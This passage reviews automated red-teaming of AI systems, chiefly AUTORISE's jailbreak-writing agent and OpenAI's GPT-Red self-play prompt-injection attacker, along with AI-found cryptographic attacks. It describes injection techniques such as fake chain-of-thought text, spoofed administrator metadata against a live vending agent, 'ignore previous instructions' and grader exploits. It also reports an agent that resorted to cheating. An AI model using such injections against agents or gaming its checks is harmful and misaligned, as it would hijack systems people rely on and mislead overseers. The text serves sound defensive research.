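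Even giving a model the paper that described a successful attack didn't significantly improve its results. These agents had more trouble carrying out ideas than coming up with them, which fits the prediction that reliability matters as much as technique. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have since become much better at working with messy code, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

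### Freedom to rewrite the attack program

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested more directly whether an agent benefits from a wider action model. Its agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.6, edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts. It needs no access to the target's internal values. After each edit, the program attacks the target for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit only if the score improves. The success rate makes up 60 percent of the score, and variety and coverage make up the rest.

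The researchers ran three versions against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each, all starting from the same nine known techniques. The table gives the share of attempts that at least two of three judging models marked as successful.

| What the agent could change | Best cycle | Average of cycles 18–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 55% | 46% |
| Settings and a library of written techniques | 83% | 64% |
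| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The unrestricted agent was barely better at its peak than the library agent, but it stayed near its peak much longer. When the library agent added a technique, its prompts counted as novel for only a cycle or two before becoming repetitive again. The unrestricted agent could also change how the program combined techniques and which ones it used for each kind of harmful request.

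Incalmo's results were the opposite, with a few ready-made actions working far better than many small ones. But that study used older agents, and a failed command could end a network attack, whereas a bad edit here wastes five minutes. The comparison of the three versions also covers only one target and apparently one run of each version.

The unrestricted agent wrote eight routines for building prompts, each a new combination of two or more of the nine starting techniques. The score's novelty measure only compares the text of each prompt with recent prompts, so it can't detect deeper novelty and would count an old trick in an unfamiliar kind of document as new.

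### A new attack on structured lattices

The strongest evidence against a limit on novelty comes from cryptography and mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the attack.

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about these points that are easy to solve with a secret key and seem infeasible without it, even for a quantum computer. Several US standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient.

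The new attack is a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly *n*^(log *n*) for a structure of size *n*, which grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*. If constants are ignored, raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 increases *n*^(log *n*) from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰ and 2^*n* from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

But the constants matter. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that breaking the current standards this way would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The new attack's advantage also appears as each component grows, but the standards gain security by adding more components of a fixed size. The group still expects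 the attack to improve.

The group assessed the attack's cost, not the originality of its method, so its statement doesn't show which kind of novelty this is. But specialists had studied these systems closely for years, and the attack overturned a belief about how quickly the systems become harder to break.

Anthropic also reported what its search failed to find, including a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. It considers this, together with new theoretical results, meaningful evidence that systems built on those lattices are secure. The failed search is informative partly because the same effort had succeeded on a related target, a rough positive control. Anthropic asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent.

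In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their unreleased models had separately found other flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement gives no technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how new these attacks are.

### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October 2026, is better evidence of an original idea, although it is not an attack. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems with many constraints that should all hold at once. Roughly, it states that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find.

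Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's version the night it was released. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying that it invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing down a value, and the test checks whether the value was encoded correctly. Moshkovitz said the code was neither the long code nor the short code, which are two standard ones. She also found the paper horribly written and still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist.

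This was a first reaction, but it came from someone who knew which constructions researchers had already tried. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof, so its correctness doesn't depend on how well anyone has understood it.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for original ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released that day. Xie grades the central construction in the Unique Games proof as new, meaning that a search found no precedent for it, though its parts are classical. The construction lets an existing theorem apply unchanged, so even this proof combines a new idea with earlier work.

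Many of the other results were combinations, and a recurring pattern was applying an established method in a new setting. Xie found no new foundational theory. The grades are provisional because an AI model did the initial reading and some literature searches were incomplete. Still, the results resemble *Claudini*'s more than the headlines suggest, with frequent recombination and occasional real invention.

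### Why some searches produce new ideas

Stronger models may explain part of the difference. The lattice attack and the Unique Games proof came from unreleased models, while *Claudini* used models that anyone could subscribe to or download. But none of these studies compared a stronger and a weaker model on the same task under the same conditions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Computing budgets also differed. One GPT-5.5 run in *Claudini* used about 260 million tokens over roughly 32 hours. Budgets for the lattice attack and the Unique Games proof aren't public, but some figures exist for two earlier results from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), in which Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a weakened version of the AES cipher. According to a comment on Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform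 Cryptanalysis* (2026), each result cost about $100,000, and the final stage of the AES work took three days and a billion output tokens.

More compute would probably not have been enough for *Claudini*, because its agent had already started cheating after it ran out of legitimate improvements. A longer run might just have produced more cheating.

How the work is organised may matter more. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and involved several agents and a human researcher. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a problem in quantum computing. Instances of an unreleased Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. This is closer to the flexible research that the *Claudini* team thought its own loop prevented.

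*Claudini*'s loss is as exact as a proof checker's verdict, so a precise success check can't explain the difference by itself. An agent can nearly always lower a loss a little by adjusting settings, so it has little reason to abandon a method that works. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so getting closer doesn't improve the result. Known methods have also failed on famous conjectures, so a proof is likely to need a new idea or a very unobvious combination of known ones.

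This also makes the comparison lopsided. Mathematicians look most closely at successes on famous problems, while *Claudini* documented an agent's ordinary work on one task, including its dead ends. To test whether agents can invent new classes of attack on AI systems, researchers would need a challenge comparable to those famous problems. They could choose a defence that resists every method in the library, including tuned versions and obvious combinations, and give the agent a goal that a program can check exactly. Slightly improving an old attack would then not help the agent.

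## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against the models it tests

The targets in *Claudini* stayed the same while the agents improved their algorithms. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learned through self-play, in which it attacked models that were learning to resist it at the same time. It mostly writes prompt injections, which OpenAI uses to test and train new models.

Developers had previously trained models on limited collections of attacks. *GPT-Red*, the paper on the system, argues that models quickly overfit to such collections and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. It cites the study of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues. Nasr also worked on GPT-Red.

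An automated attacker can keep supplying new attacks for as long as the developer pays for computing power, provided it doesn't start repeating itself. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. By December 2025, the company was using reinforcement learning to find ways to hijack its browser agent, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

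GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

### One round of self-play

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to go through some emails and list the costs of a school trip. A round of training on this task would have seven steps:

1. The training program picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models.
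2. It picks a goal and a place where the attacker may write. Here GPT-Red may rewrite the body of the coach company's email, and its goal is to make the agent delete a folder. GPT-Red also sees the teacher's request and the original email.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it with a tool that puts the draft into the email and runs the defender. It sees how the defender responded, revises the draft and tries again. When it is satisfied or time runs out, it submits a final version.
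4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules, for example on length or format. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
5. The training program puts the final version into the email, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender deletes the folder. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and lists the costs.
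7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

The defender has to finish the teacher's task because a model that ignored every email couldn't be hijacked this way but would be useless.

The testing tool in step 3 makes GPT-Red a much more efficient attacker. The OpenAI team showed this with an attacker that had no special training. For the same number of queries to the defender, revising one attack in response to the results worked better than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

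GPT-Red can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one exercise, it had to find a secret four-digit PIN and learned to split the remaining possibilities into groups with each query. Even halving the possibilities each time would find one PIN among 10,000 in at most 14 queries, while guessing one PIN at a time would take about 5,000 on average.

### What people decided in advance

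GPT-Red can write almost any text, but people decided where it can put that text. It can change a single tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a small set of ordinary files. It can't change privileged files, such as the one where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. These limits keep the attacks realistic, since a criminal might control a web page but not the search engine that returns it.

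People also supplied the tasks. The team took exercises that OpenAI already used to teach its models web browsing, programming and other skills, and added a place for an attack to each. This gave GPT-Red a wide range of realistic tasks with little extra work. Some attacks had to arrive as images, such as a receipt with a false web address on it.

The goals also came with the tasks and included stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. For jailbreaks, a language model compared the defender's answer with the most harmful answer possible. Two filters stopped GPT-Red from earning easy rewards. One rejected requests that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate or reword it, and the other rejected messages that no real user would plausibly send.

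GPT-Red has some advantages over a criminal. It can practise on the defender, and it often sees the probability of each token in the defender's output. But its attacks are more restricted. A criminal could plant text in several places, or look for a route into the system that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. According to the second prediction, these are the attacks GPT-Red is most likely to miss.

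### One defender or many

When the team trained the attacker against a single defender in preliminary experiments, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. The attacking model that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 had collapsed in a similar way. This happens because an attacker that has found an attack that works earns no extra reward for looking for a different one.

The team therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied set of defenders, including models that were very robust to different kinds of attack. A trick that works on one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker does better if it first probes each one for its particular weakness. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks often failed because the attacker had learned to tailor them to each model.

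Training the defenders along with the attacker also helped. In a large run, the attacker's success rate against a given defender rose when the attacker found a new strategy, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next strategy. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker kept its old strategies as it learned new ones. When the team trained only the attacker, it became better at breaking the defender it had trained against but worse at breaking others.

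This is good evidence that variety in the defenders matters, but the team judged the variety of GPT-Red's final attacks mostly by reading them. It didn't count the distinct weaknesses the attacks exploited, which would be hard for the reasons given earlier.

### Attacks on the grader

Some of the attackers' successes came from ambiguous rules. In one exercise, the developer told the defender never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The team says its attacking models often exploit such edge cases. One training run specialised in them so heavily that OpenAI turned its attacks into a separate benchmark.

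Other successful attacks revealed a real weakness but hardly a security problem. In one, the defender had to answer in a strict data format, and the attacker asked for an answer with at least 50 nested levels. Models have trouble keeping track of so many brackets, and one mistake makes the answer invalid. The defender then breaks its developer's instruction through a formatting error rather than by obeying the attacker.

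These attacks support the fifth prediction, that automated adversaries will exploit a faulty success check. In self-play, a faulty check can also affect the defender, because the defender learns from the same results. If the grader penalizes every answer in Chinese, the defender may learn to avoid Chinese, which would look like improved robustness.

OpenAI updated its tests before publishing its later results. It reports in an August addition to the GPT-5.6 system card that it improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make the grader harder to exploit, but it doesn't give the share of earlier successes that came from ambiguous grading.

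### The comparison with human attackers

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition, which differ from GPT-Red's training tasks. The researchers replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one that GPT-Red wrote to attack GPT-5.1. *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's announcement of the system, reports that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attacks.

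The 13 percent figure for humans seems to describe individual attacks from the competition's dataset, whereas GPT-Red could test and revise each attack on the target before submitting it. The figure probably doesn't represent what all the contestants achieved together, because people in the competition broke even the most robust model in about a third of the scenarios.

The results for ordinary GPT-5.5 help separate the effect of this access from the effect of training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target. A good part of GPT-Red's lead over people may therefore come from being able to test its attacks. But GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, and this part of its lead must come from training.

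The *GPT-Red* paper warns that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider. The comparison could not have detected this human advantage, since OpenAI gave GPT-Red both the scenarios and the goals.

### Ten data thefts and a vending machine

In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a GPT-5.4 mini coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The attackers could choose which scenario to work on next and apply what they had learned from one to another. Each made three separate runs. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that training mattered most where the obvious attacks had failed.

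The third test had a real target, an AI agent called Vendy that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The company Andon Labs built it. Vendy talks to customers in the messaging app Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, along with three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the minimum allowed
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents
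- cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red achieved all three against the live agent. Its message included false metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The success check is very reliable because it is easy to verify whether a price changed. The test shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a running system.

It is only one system, though, and the method was familiar from the attack on Clawith. In both cases, an ordinary software check of the sender's authority would probably have stopped the attack. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it announced GPT-Red.

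### Fake reasoning

Early in training, the attackers mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later they found a more original attack, which OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and these attacks imitate that writing. In one example, a search result contained text that looked like the defender's own reasoning about a company policy and ended in a decision to run a command. The defender treated this reasoning as its own and sent simulated user data to the attacker.

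An early version of GPT-Red found the style, which was new to the team. *GPT-Red* reports that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it independently at about the same time. Their discovery makes it less likely that the team failed to recognise a known style, but it also shows that human researchers could find it in early 2026.

Of the cases covered here, this is the best candidate for a new class of attack that an automated adversary found against AI models. Attackers had long posed as administrators or imitated system messages to get the model to obey them, but these attackers pose as the model itself and exploit a habit that older chatbots didn't have. Under a broader definition of the classes, this could still count as another impersonation attack.

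Most of the other attacks look more familiar. At least three of the eight randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix use fake reasoning, and two of those also use a fake system message. Another imitates a routine error in a software project. Finding one new idea among many variations and combinations fits the third prediction, which allowed for occasional inventions.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

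OpenAI used GPT-Red's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models, and then tested how well the models resisted attack.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red, adapting to the target | under 4% of attempts |
| Attacks, datasets and a whole field of tasks held out from training | Strong or unfamiliar attacks | 11% to just under 50% |
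| Replay of the competition's attacks | People, in 2025 | none |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| Fake reasoning | An attacker that specialised in it | 4.1% |

The second row shows the hardest test. The team sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The team also held out one dataset from each field and all tasks in which an agent works on software. GPT-5.6 resisted 50 to 89 percent of these attacks, so it had learned something more general than a list of attacks to avoid, but many of the stronger attacks still worked. Grading errors also kept some scores below 100 percent.

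The perfect score on replayed human attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. The attackers wrote those attacks for older models, and such attacks also rarely work on recent Gemini models, which were not trained against GPT-Red.

The figure of under 4 percent is the share of attempts that succeeded, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84 percent against GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives 3.77 percent for Sol, the largest of the three models. If every attempt had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 85 percent of the time, which is almost the same as GPT-Red's 84 percent. The share of broken scenarios would be lower if the successes clustered in a few weak ones.

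It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, and each new model also differed from the last in other ways. A smaller controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. The team trained one copy of the same model against each of three attackers: a self-play attacker, a fixed attacker with the testing tool, and a fixed attacker without it. The copy trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on tests it had not trained on.

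GPT-Red had little training on jailbreaks, and OpenAI used only its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors on OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over several messages. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still revising the test, but they also suggest that the gains were largest for the kind of attack GPT-Red was mainly trained on and did not spread far beyond it. Nasr and colleagues had described the same limit in image classifiers.

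Making a system more robust can make it less useful, as happened with the filter PIGuard. *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the model did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

### When one laboratory builds the attacker, the target and the test

GPT-Red found flaws in older models, so its failed attacks on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that the new model is robust. They are weaker evidence than GPT-Red's record against GPT-5.1 suggests, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. That training removes the flaws that GPT-Red is good at finding and may leave others, which GPT-Red is more likely to miss. To measure how often it misses them, OpenAI would need a positive control, such as a copy of GPT-5.6 with a kind of weakness that GPT-Red had never practised on.

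The attacker and the target also share a common ancestry, which may give them the same blind spots. OpenAI also wrote the rules for what counts as a success. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it. TechRepublic concluded in August that independent tests were still needed to show how far the results extend to other applications.

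OpenAI has since made some of its own tests more independent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used for training. A second test used held-out attackers that could adapt over several messages and were quite different from the training attackers. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

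OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach for indirect prompt injection, and the success rate per attempt fell from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent for Astra. At Astra's rate, 50 independent attempts would have a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of direct injection attempts, so that test can't measure further progress.

Held-out attackers still come from the same laboratory. The GPT-5.6 system card describes testing that included outsiders, although it concerns jailbreaks of the complete system and not prompt injections. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to one A100 chip running for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many different requests. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, a model given the best of these jailbreaks solved 83 percent of the tasks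 in a hacking benchmark, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbreak got through on 10 percent of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

AISI then found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its own tests, often within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

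AISI had advantages that real attackers lack. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the safeguards' verdicts as it worked. The card doesn't describe how far AISI automated its search, so the result isn't evidence that people find flaws better than machines do. But it shows that a developer can search for flaws on a huge scale, fix the ones it finds, and still miss others that a separate team discovers quickly.

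In late 2026, the laboratories therefore combine several kinds of tester. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used its automated search, its own experts and four private red-teaming organisations. Those organisations spent more than a month on the system, using both human and automated methods. OpenAI planned to keep the automated search running after release. For Astra, it reran old jailbreaks to check that they no longer worked, ran its newest attackers against the model, and had Gray Swan test the model's resistance to prompt injection.

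Anthropic also relies on outside tests. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. One of its system cards has separate sections for external red teaming and adaptive attackers, and the section on adaptive attackers includes a live bug bounty. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report, so people with different tools and ideas have a reason to keep looking.
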